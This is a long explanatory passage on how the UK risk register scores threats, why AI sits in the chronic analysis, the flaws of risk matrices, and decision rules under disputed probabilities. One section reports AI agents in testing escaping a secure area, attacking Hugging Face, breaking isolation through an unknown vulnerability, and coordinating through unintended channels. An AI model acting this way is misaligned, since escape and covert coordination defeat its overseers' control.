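The new record will become useful sooner for common events than for rare ones. In a Poisson process, the typical error in a count is about its square root. If Japan's 830 reports were independent, they would fix the rate of breaches to within about 3.5% after little more than two weeks. But even a decade without a rare disaster is little evidence of how often such disasters happen. Insurers may soon have a good estimate of what routine AI-assisted crime costs, but they will probably still need invented scenarios in the 2030s for an attack that stops national payments.

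## Ranking both kinds of threat in a national risk register

A government may have decades of data on oil shocks and only invented scenarios for an AI-led attack, but it still has to decide how much to prepare for each. Many governments use a risk register, in which officials score each threat for likelihood and impact and plot it on a single chart. The UK keeps a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026, while the war in the Gulf was still keeping energy prices high. It has 95 entries, including floods, cyberattacks and nuclear war between other countries.

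### How a threat gets its score

Each threat has an owner, usually the department that deals with the subject from day to day, which writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". Without this rule, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Owners also have to support the scenario with background information such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, which is much easier to do for a flood than for a two-year-old technology.

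Excluding extremes makes the register less useful for threats with a large tail risk, the risk of a rare outcome far worse than the usual range. Suppose an AI-enabled attack has a 5% chance of causing £10 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing £2 trillion. The expected losses are £500 million and £2 billion. If the owner excludes the £2 trillion outcome as an extreme and writes a scenario about the £10 billion attack, the register will leave out 80% of the total expected loss.

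The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious threats, which can change faster. The table shows the five likelihood bands, each converted to a chance per year.

| Score | Chance over the period | Yearly chance, non-malicious (5 years) | Yearly chance, malicious (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
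| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |

A pandemic and a cyberattack on data centres both score 4 for likelihood, but their likelihood is assessed over different periods, which implies that the cyberattack is roughly two and a half times as likely in any one year. The verbal labels can also confuse. The government calls a chance of 5–25% "high", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* described the same band as "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense, since an event with a 15% chance probably won't happen, but 15% is high for a national emergency.

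Impact also runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Owners consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment, and the most severe consequences determine the score. In the 2023 edition, a moderate impact meant 41 to 200 deaths or a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, and a catastrophic impact meant more than 1,000 deaths or a cost of tens of billions or more. Infosecurity Magazine quotes similar figures for the 2026 entries rated moderate.

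Panels of outside experts then challenge the scores. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), an independent chairperson leads each panel. Once the scores are final, officials plot each risk on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood against impact.

Since 2023, the assessment underlying the register has applied a two-year limit only to malicious threats. One account of the process says the assessment ignores anything more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, but that two-year limit is out of date for other risks. A ministerial answer in Streetguide's *Emergencies* (2019) applied it to every risk, and Resilience First (2021) described the 2020 edition in the same way. The UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, from the assessment's early days, describes an approach that looked 20 years ahead.

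The 2026 guide sets no minimum probability, so a threat with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year, or 0.005% over five years, would fit in the lowest band. Officials can still leave out very unlikely threats, because the assessment was never meant to cover every risk. It aims for a representative range, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, from which planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share.

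### Energy, conflict and AI in the 2026 edition

Disruption to gas supplies has a 1–5% likelihood and a significant impact, the second-highest level. It shares that cell of the matrix with major flooding, attacks on infrastructure with conventional weapons, and "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". Officials have long records of floods and gas shortages, but they placed the nuclear scenario without any record of a nuclear exchange between other countries.

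The 2023 edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* included an entry on disruption to global oil trade routes, before the Hormuz crisis. In July 2026 the government removed the entry on Russian gas because the UK now depends on it much less. The government can therefore remove a geopolitical threat from the register when the country becomes less exposed to it, even if the state behind it remains just as hostile.

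The guide counts an attack on the British mainland or on a NATO ally among the most significant risks, but it gives neither a public score on the matrix, and the government keeps some sensitive material secret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has criticised the register for leaving these attacks unscored while scoring an attack on a country outside NATO.

AI is missing from the matrix for a different reason. The register scores acute risks, which are discrete emergencies such as a fire or a terrorist attack. AI counts as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that gradually does harm and can make emergencies more likely or worse. The UK government assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025. The analysis covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change, demographic change and the "use and capability" of AI, and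 gives none of them a probability.

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss of control, according to the exchange published by Parallel Parliament, a website that carries parliamentary records. He did not commit either way on including the scenarios in the next register.

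The July edition did not add it. The guide describes seven new risks:

- digital resilience failure, such as the worldwide IT outage of July 2024
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

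The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) also gives the total as seven, but mentions a cyberattack on police systems, which is not on the guide's list. Together the two documents name eight additions, possibly because officials count one as a new version of an older entry.

AI has no entry of its own, but it influenced several of these entries. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI, and according to the guide, AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The government's progress report on resilience, published the same day, also separated AI from the war, discussing the closure of Hormuz under the risks of "2026 and beyond" and AI under "longer term challenges".

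### Should AI have an acute entry?

The government treats AI as a chronic risk mainly because, according to the Chronic Risks Analysis, such risks are so systemic and enduring that "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" work less well for them. This reasoning is convincing for AI as a whole because AI, like climate change, is not a single event whose chance of happening in the next five years anyone could sensibly estimate.

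Officials also plan for consequences rather than causes. A hospital needs the same generators whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI agent cut off its electricity. Chronic risks are supposed to affect the scores for acute risks, because the owner of each acute risk must provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks make that emergency worse.

However, putting a subject in the chronic analysis does not rule out acute entries about it. Several subjects have both.

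| Subject in the Chronic Risks Analysis | Related acute entries in 2026 |
|---|---|
| State threats | Attacks on infrastructure, disruption of space systems |
| Cyber security threats | Cyberattacks on data and water infrastructure |
| Terrorism | Attacks in public places, chemical and biological attacks |
| Climate change | Heatwaves, three kinds of flooding |
| Artificial intelligence | None specific to AI |

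Critics can therefore ask for an entry on an acute AI risk under the government's existing method, but they need to describe a particular emergency, as the owners of the climate risks did with heatwaves.

Within two weeks of the register's publication, OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about several such cases in *Artificial intelligence update*, including one in which an agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated environment and another in which hundreds of agents coordinated through unintended channels for several days.

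These events resemble acute risks because they had a beginning and an end and required a quick response. They were also small, and all arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan thought that standard security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. They show that agents can escape, but provide little evidence of how often an escape would cause a national emergency. However, the matrix includes nuclear miscalculation despite a lack of past disasters.

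The argument from common consequences is also weaker for runaway agents than for power cuts. Generators would keep a hospital open but would not stop the agents. Someone would have to find the computers running the agents, decide whether to shut down a commercial service that millions of people used, and persuade a foreign company to cooperate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has argued for emergency powers to do this. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the powers would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis.

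By October, three months after publishing a register that included no acute AI emergency, the government had accepted part of this reasoning. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Narayan had already announced money for a team to respond to such incidents.

An entry in the register would still matter, because it would make a department responsible for the emergency and subject the risk to regular scoring and expert challenge. The UK Government's follow-up to the Covid-19 Inquiry explained, for instance, that if the national grid failed, the energy department would work with the system operator to restore power while other departments dealt with the effects on their own sectors. Without an entry for runaway agents, the technology department, the Cabinet Office and the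 National Cyber Security Centre could each reasonably expect another to lead.

Some campaigners want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be formally recognised as a threat to national and global security. Ahmed reports that more than 125 UK lawmakers support this. Such recognition would be a political statement about a technology rather than a planning scenario. An emergency planner could do more with a narrower entry, such as AI agents escaping from a developer, taking over accounts at several cloud companies and staying active for ten days.

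That entry would be hard to score because officials would have to decide whether an escape is an accident or a malicious threat, and Britain assesses the two over different periods. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary, put the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10–20%. If an escape counted as an accident, the five-year period would apply and the risk would score 4 on the British scale. If it counted as malicious, the period would be two years. At the same yearly rate, the chance would then be about 4–9%, which straddles scores 3 and 4.

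### What the matrix hides

Each cell of the matrix covers a range of risk levels, and the range is widest in the lowest likelihood band. Suppose one threat has a 0.19% chance of happening and another has a 0.001% chance, and each would cost £100 billion. Their expected losses are £190 million and £1 million, but both threats score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they appear in the same cell.

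The bands between 0.2% and 25% are much narrower, with the top of each only five times the bottom. If officials divided the range below 0.2% in the same way, they would add limits at 0.04%, 0.008% and 0.0016%, and the two threats would be three bands apart. It may be hard, though, to tell a 0.001% threat from a 0.01% one. Insurers can sometimes do it for earthquakes, but probably not for AI.

Giving a risk a single position on the matrix also hides disagreement among experts. Suppose their estimates of the chance of an AI emergency range from 0.01% to 5%. This range covers the three lowest likelihood bands, and for a loss of £100 billion it implies an expected loss of between £10 million and £5 billion. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest estimates is about 2.5%, which scores 3, while their geometric mean is about 0.22%, which scores 2. Using only the lowest estimate would give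 a score of 1. A minister reading the finished matrix would see one score and could not tell that it depended on how officials had chosen or combined the estimates.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that for digital outages, a new entry in 2026, the government put the likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25% and the impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The guide gives digital resilience failure, which appears to be the same risk, a single position at 5–25% and significant. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that cyberattacks similarly had a single overall rating of moderate in 2023, although one that shut down the whole electricity network would be catastrophic.

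The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as in most national registers, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

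A simple risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and loss each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard rates as high if it is above 0.5 on both scales, medium if it is above on one, and low if it is above on neither. Suppose also that each hazard's likelihood and loss add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a loss of 0.1 rates as medium, and its expected loss (likelihood times loss) is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales rates as low, but its expected loss is about 0.14, more than twice as much. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so someone who spent money on the medium hazards first would be putting the smaller expected losses ahead of the larger ones.

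The British matrix avoids the worst of this problem because its bands for deaths and likelihood mostly widen about fivefold at each step. A threat that is one band likelier and one band less deadly than another therefore has roughly the same expected number of deaths, so the middle of the matrix is a fair guide. The matrix is less reliable at its edges, where the bands are open-ended. In 2026 a pandemic and a failure of the water supply share a cell because both are rated catastrophic with a likelihood of 5–25%. The catastrophic band starts at about 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same impact rating as one that killed 200,000.

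An analyst would put the most extreme wars and AI disasters at those edges, because they are very unlikely in any five-year period and have no obvious limit on the damage. The matrix is therefore better at ranking floods against power cuts than at ranking a nuclear war against a loss of control over AI. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool and not a prediction, which is a good defence if planners use it only to imagine emergencies, but a weaker one when the government uses the same scores to name the country's most significant risks.

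### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

The UK learned in 2020 that a country can be unprepared even for a threat at the top of its risk register. Pandemic influenza had been among the register's highest-ranked risks for more than a decade. According to the 2017 edition, a flu pandemic could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. Other new infectious diseases were listed separately as a far smaller danger, with up to 100 deaths.

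COVID-19 belonged in the smaller category, diseases other than influenza. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, recalled in a debate that officials had described the British assessment as an international "gold standard" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By then about 211,000 people had died, more than 2,000 times the estimate for such a disease.

The number of deaths was well within the range for influenza, so the government had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be, but it had planned for only one kind of virus. Officials assumed that nobody could stop influenza from spreading, so their strategy concentrated on antiviral drugs, vaccines and coping with the sick. They had done much less to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, which some Asian countries used to contain the coronavirus in early 2020.

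Official reviews criticised the method as well as the plans. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) came out of Arbuthnot's inquiry. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records criticism that the assessment was biased against unlikely but severe risks and handled long-term ones badly, with artificial general intelligence as one example. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The UK Government agreed with the spirit of the report and accepted many of its recommendations.

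In July 2024 Heather Hallett, the chair of the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk and assess a wider range, including long-term risks and combinations of risks. The government has since extended its pandemic planning to all five routes by which diseases spread, and the 2026 edition of the register plans for "disease X", an unknown pathogen. But the register still describes a single scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee judged in *Are we ready?* (November 2026) that plans were largely out of date because they dealt with one emergency at a time, and that the government "appears complacent".

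Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI. After the summer of 2026, they would naturally write an acute-risk entry about agents that escape from a developer's test environment. Planners might then prepare to contain an escape but have no plan for agents that cause harm inside systems that a bank or ministry has deliberately let them use. Two or three short scenarios would prepare planners better than one detailed scenario, even if officials couldn't reliably estimate the probability of any of them.

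### Changes that would help

The simplest improvement would be to add a line to the chart for each risk, showing the range of experts' estimates. Planners could still use a single position for exercises. Floods would have short lines, while an AI emergency with estimates from 0.01% to 5% would have a line across three bands, so a minister could see that its rank was mostly a matter of judgement. Some ministers would pick whichever end of the range suited them, but they can already do that in private by choosing their expert. Publishing the range would at least let others notice.

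Switzerland's 2020 national risk analysis uses two charts. One plots natural hazards and accidents by frequency and by damage in francs. The other covers terrorist attacks and other deliberate acts, and experts rate how plausible each one is instead of estimating a frequency. This is more honest about what the experts know, but the charts don't show whether a flood or an attack deserves more money, which is the comparison a finance ministry most needs. Plotting ranges on a single chart would allow that comparison and still show the uncertainty.

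Officials could also mark the strength of the evidence. A range alone does not show whether estimates differ because the danger varies from year to year or because everyone is guessing. The US has a model for this. The Department of Homeland Security asked for a new national risk assessment in 2016, and the method in RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) measures predictability and precision as well as frequency. A simple grade would be enough for a British version: A for a long record of similar events, B for a trusted model or a partial record, and C for expert judgement alone. Gas shortages might get a B, while nuclear miscalculation and loss of control over AI would both get a C. Nick Wilson and a co-author have criticised risk matrices for hiding this kind of uncertainty, along with disagreements over values.

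A low grade for evidence should lead to more research on a threat rather than a lower rank. Otherwise, departments would have a reason not to study threats they don't want to pay to address.

Finally, the government could list the threats it considered and left out, and briefly say why. A reader of the 2026 register cannot tell whether officials judged an AI emergency too unlikely, put it in another document or never discussed it. The Lords committee of 2021 wanted a presumption in favour of publishing the assessment unless that would directly harm national security, according to WiredGov. Some omissions would have to remain secret, since a list of attacks the government hasn't planned for would interest a hostile state. But the government's Chronic Risks Analysis already includes end-to-end encryption among its 26 risks without a chapter on it, and a footnote explains that the analysis is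 under review. A similar note on loss of control would have taken little space in the July register, and Parliament could have asked a year later what the review had found.

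## Choosing between protections when probabilities are disputed

Even if a risk register listed every expert's estimate, a finance minister would still have to decide which protections to buy. Suppose the minister has £10 billion to spend and three plans to choose from. The energy plan (A) spends it all on fuel storage and alternative supplies. The cyber plan (B) spends it all on protecting payments and other essential services against an AI-enabled cyber failure. The split plan (C) divides the money between the two. The table shows invented losses under each plan in billions of pounds, including the £10 billion spent.

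| What happens | Energy plan (A) | Cyber plan (B) | Split plan (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Energy shock | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Cyber failure | 210 | 100 | 130 |

In both disasters the split plan does better than the average of the other two, because the first few billion pounds spent on a protection usually achieve the most. The ministry's officials agree on all these losses and on a 20% chance of an energy shock over the life of the plans. For simplicity, they assume that the two disasters will not both happen. They disagree only about *q*, the chance of a cyber failure.

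### Minimising the expected loss

The first rule picks the plan with the lowest expected loss. The chance of no event is 0.8 − *q*, so the expected losses in billions of pounds are:

- Energy plan: 0.2 × 40 + 210*q* + 10 × (0.8 − *q*) = 16 + 200*q*
- Cyber plan: 0.2 × 90 + 100*q* + 10 × (0.8 − *q*) = 26 + 90*q*
- Split plan: 0.2 × 60 + 130*q* + 10 × (0.8 − *q*) = 20 + 120*q*

The energy plan has the lowest expected loss if *q* is below 5%, the split plan if it is between 5% and 20%, and the cyber plan if it is above 20%. Moving from the energy plan to the split plan adds £20 billion to the cost of an energy shock, or £4 billion on average, and saves £80 billion in a cyber failure. The average saving is £80*q* billion, which reaches £4 billion when *q* is 5%. Moving from the split plan to the cyber plan adds £30 billion to the cost of an energy shock and saves the same amount in a cyber failure,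 so it lowers the expected loss only if a cyber failure is more likely than an energy shock.

Followers of Leonard Savage defend this rule as the only consistent one. It also has practical appeal for governments because they make many such decisions. If their probabilities are about right and no single loss is ruinous, choosing the lowest expected loss each time should minimize their total losses in the long run.

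The main objection is that the answer depends on *q*, which nobody knows. The AI experts surveyed in late 2025 put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%. Using that figure for *q* would favour the cyber plan, while using the forecasting tournaments' figures of well under 1% would favour the energy plan.

Savage's followers reply that whatever the minister chooses will imply a value of *q*. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) objects that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. This does not mean that the dogs know the odds, and regulators' choices do not show that they know them either.

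Officials who know nothing about the odds sometimes treat every outcome as equally likely. With a one-in-three chance of each outcome, the cyber and split plans tie, at about £67 billion. But if officials list a payments failure and a power grid failure as separate outcomes with the same losses, and weight all four outcomes equally, the cyber plan wins. If they instead divide the energy shock into an oil shock and a gas shock, the split plan wins. The choice then depends on how officials divide up the outcomes, and Sunstein calls the principle of equal weighting essentially arbitrary.

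The expected-loss rule is still useful when the dispute is narrow. If one official thinks *q* is 7% and another thinks it is 15%, they don't need to settle the disagreement, because the split plan is best in both cases. Sometimes no probabilities are necessary. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having even at the low end.

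### Planning for the worst case

The worst-case rule selects the plan whose largest loss is smallest. Decision theorists associate it with the statistician Abraham Wald, and philosophers usually call it maximin because it maximises the minimum outcome. The largest loss is £210 billion under the energy plan, £100 billion under the cyber plan and £130 billion under the split plan, so the rule favours the cyber plan. A divided committee may like the rule because nobody has to estimate *q*.

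However, it ignores almost everything else in the table. The cyber plan would still be chosen if its loss in an energy shock were £129 billion instead of £90 billion, even if everyone expected an energy shock and almost nobody expected a cyber failure.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but thought it attractive in some circumstances. The philosopher John Rawls had described three conditions that favour it: people cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

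The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

Most real precautions require giving up something valuable. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing very large gains in health, safety and income. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by guarding against it. Policymakers may be able to answer both questions even when the probabilities are unknown.

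In the ministry's example, moving from the energy plan to the split plan reduces the worst loss by £80 billion but adds £20 billion to the cost of an energy shock. Moving from the split plan to the cyber plan reduces the worst loss by another £30 billion but adds another £30 billion to the cost of an energy shock. The argument for leaving the energy plan is therefore much stronger than the argument for going all the way to the cyber plan, which is the choice under the worst-case rule.

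Economists often object that the worst-case rule makes sense only for people with an infinite dislike of risk. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong when the probabilities are truly unknown, because it assumes that people have probabilities to ignore. But he accepts a version of the objection when people know the probability lies in a low range. If the officials could show that *q* was between 1% and 4%, the energy plan would have the lowest expected loss throughout that range, but officials following the worst-case rule would still reject it.

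Sunstein imagines a society that faces a long list of possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equally long list of very bad but not catastrophic events, some of them 90% likely. It can prevent any of them, but each at a high price. If it followed the worst-case rule, it might spend everything on the first list and have nothing left to prevent the events that were 90% likely.

Sunstein nevertheless ends by supporting strong protection against catastrophes of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. If people take too many precautions as a result, he writes, "well, so be it." That is hard to reconcile with his own example, because a finance ministry that spends too much on precautions against one danger has less to spend on protecting people against others.

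### The precautionary principle

Governments often express a similar idea as the precautionary principle. In the version they adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require people who want to do something risky to show first that it is safe.

Critics argue that the strong version blocks every option, because precautions create risks too. A regulator could use it to stop banks from adopting frontier AI, since the models might fail or leak data. But keeping AI out of banks is also risky, because attackers might then find the flaws in banks' software first. In the ministry's example, nobody could show that any of the three plans was safe, because the energy plan leaves the country exposed to a cyber failure, the cyber plan leaves it exposed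 to an energy shock, and the split plan leaves it partly exposed to both.

Gardiner's answer is to apply the principle only when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. These limits keep the principle from blocking everything, but people still have to decide which threats are realistic and which gains hardly matter. Gardiner thought the principle suited genetically modified crops as well as climate change, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein considers the crop and nuclear examples badly out of date. People had probably underestimated what they would give up by avoiding these risks.

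The Rio version survives these objections. It is a good reply to an official who wants to spend nothing on cyber protection until someone has measured *q*, but it does not help the minister choose between the cyber plan and the split plan.

### Minimising regret

Savage also proposed minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. For each outcome, officials find the plan that would have been best and calculate how much more each other plan would lose. This difference is the plan's regret. The rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

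| Regret, £ billion | Energy plan (A) | Cyber plan (B) | Split plan (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy shock | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Cyber failure | 110 | 0 | 30 |
| Largest regret | 110 | 50 | 30 |

The regret rule favours the split plan. Its defenders like that it excludes losses nobody could have avoided. A cyber failure costs at least £100 billion under every plan, so this amount should not affect the choice, but the worst-case rule counts it. Regret also resembles the question a public inquiry would ask after a disaster, which is how much better the government could have done with the money it had.

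The rule's best-known weakness is that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose an official proposes plan D, which spends the £10 billion on cyber protection and also moves the engineers who maintain emergency fuel supplies to cyber work. It would lose £150 billion in an energy shock and £70 billion in a cyber failure. The smallest possible loss in a cyber failure falls from £100 billion to £70 billion, so every other plan's regret there rises by £30 billion. The largest regrets become £140 billion for the energy plan, £50 billion for the cyber plan, £60 billion for the split plan and £110 billion for plan D. The rule now selects the cyber plan, although neither it nor the split plan has changed.

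One can defend this, since plan D shows that the government could keep the cost of a cyber failure below £100 billion. But it also lets an official who prefers the cyber plan get it chosen by proposing an extreme alternative. Neither of the other rules has this problem. A ministry that uses regret should settle the list of options before anyone calculates the result, and include only plans it would seriously consider funding. Plan D has the lowest expected loss only if *q* is above 40%, so an official who proposes it should have to defend a figure that high.

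Minimax regret also leaves out whatever people know about the probabilities. It would select the split plan even if everyone agreed that *q* was 0.1%, although the energy plan's expected loss would then be almost £4 billion lower.

### The dismal theorem

So far, the officials have assumed that a cyber failure costs at most £210 billion. A real failure might cost far more, and the chance of an extreme loss can matter more than everything else in the calculation.

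Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that does £100 billion of harm, which adds £1 billion to the expected loss. Suppose there is also an endless series of worse disasters, each half as likely as the one before. If each does one and a half times as much harm as the last, each adds less to the expected loss, and the total is £4 billion. If each does three times as much harm, each adds more. The first ten disasters then add £113 billion, the first twenty add about £6.6 trillion, and the total has no limit.

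Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that some real dangers resemble the second series. His dismal theorem concerns what people would pay today for a little extra consumption in a future that might be disastrous. Let *c* be future consumption, with today's consumption equal to 1. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit is worth *c*^(−η), where η measures how much people dislike risk. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1% of what they had.

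Now let *y* be the logarithm of *c*, so that a large negative *y* means ruin, and let *f*(*y*) be its probability density. The amount people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

*E*[*M*] = β ∫ *e*^(−η*y*) *f*(*y*) d*y*

where β is a discount for having to wait. If *f* is the familiar bell curve and people know how wide it is, the probability of ruin falls so quickly that the answer is finite. In practice, however, they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, *n*, and it may be larger than it looks. Once they allow for this, the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly, roughly as |*y*|^−(*n*+*k*), where *k* reflects what they knew beforehand. The tail of the distribution has become "fat".

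If *n* + *k* is 10 and η is 2, then between *y* = −10 and *y* = −20 the probability density falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of about 485 million. The integral is therefore infinite. More data would make *n* larger, so the value would start to outgrow the fall in density only at more negative values of *y*, but no finite amount of data would make the integral finite.

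Nobody can pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman puts a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction. The theorem is then

lim *E*[*M* | λ] = ∞ as λ → ∞

For any particular λ the answer is finite, but it can be enormous, and λ is very hard to measure. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100, roughly the figure economists use for an individual's life, and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. An analyst who ignores outcomes that bad could miss most of what matters. Weitzman makes an exception for dangers whose total damage has a known limit, such as those that affect only a small part of society's wealth.

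William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions do not hold for many uncertain dangers. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. This assumption implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy civilisation, however small the chance of a collision. But societies accept some tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

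Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail is not enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose that as *c* approaches zero, its probability density shrinks like *c*^*k*, where *k* now describes only the shape of the tail. The expected value of an extra unit is finite if η is less than *k* + 1. To estimate *k*, he examined economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the ten-year periods, but the worst falls were rare enough to suggest that *k* was around 3. The theorem would then require η to be at least 4. Nordhaus thought this was higher than people normally show, and Weitzman used 2 in his own calculations.

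This evidence is weaker than it looks for dangers that could affect the whole world at once, because most of the countries in the data could still trade with others or receive aid while their own economies collapsed. Past national disasters may not show how likely a global one is, just as partial oil disruptions did not show what a full closure of Hormuz would do.

His most useful point for a ministry is that the theorem does not include policy options. An enormous expected loss matters to a choice only if the options would change it. Suppose the ministry in the example also faces a severe cyber failure, one-tenth as likely as the ordinary one and ten times as harmful. If each plan reduces this harm by the same proportion as it does for the ordinary failure, the energy plan stops being the best when *q* exceeds 2.5% instead of 5%. Adding a third level, again one-tenth as likely and ten times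 as harmful, lowers the threshold to about 1.7%. But if no plan reduces the harm from these worse failures, the threshold stays at 5%.

Nordhaus proposed a similar check for rules on building near an earthquake fault. Planners might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance from the fault stops changing, they can ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on the rarest earthquakes, and planners have to think about them much harder.

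The theorem remains useful as a warning against leaving out the worst outcomes without checking whether they affect the choice. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particulars. Nordhaus found no convincing case of a danger that met the theorem's conditions, but he thought that several possible disasters, including "robotic enslavement", deserved careful attention.

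### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

The asteroid example leads to a problem with using expected losses. Suppose a campaigner claims a new technology has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation, and values civilisation at £10 quadrillion, or roughly a century of world output. The expected loss is £10 billion, the minister's whole budget. If the minister objects that the probability is one in a billion, the campaigner can count future generations and make the loss a thousand times larger, which brings the expected loss back to £10 billion.

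Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet favourable.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but it can fail badly when there are many small risks. The rule would ignore each of a thousand separate threats with a probability of one in two million, even though the chance that at least one happens is about one in 2,000. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic is more flexible, because it depends on whether there is a believable account of how the disaster would happen, not just on a number.

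A second response is to ask what the money would achieve. The campaigner has to show that spending £10 billion would reduce the probability without creating an equally speculative danger. For instance, an automated system for defending networks against hostile AI might go wrong. When nobody can tell whether a measure would raise or lower a one-in-a-million risk, the size of the stakes is no reason to fund it.

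Many warnings about AI, however, involve probabilities too high to count as Pascal's mugging. Even the lowest of the forecasting tournaments' estimates, 0.01%, is a hundred times one in a million. Governments plan for risks as small as 0.01% in other fields. The Netherlands, for example, long designed its most important sea defences to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. People can reasonably dispute the evidence for the AI estimates, but the estimates are large enough to consider.

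### Robust decision making

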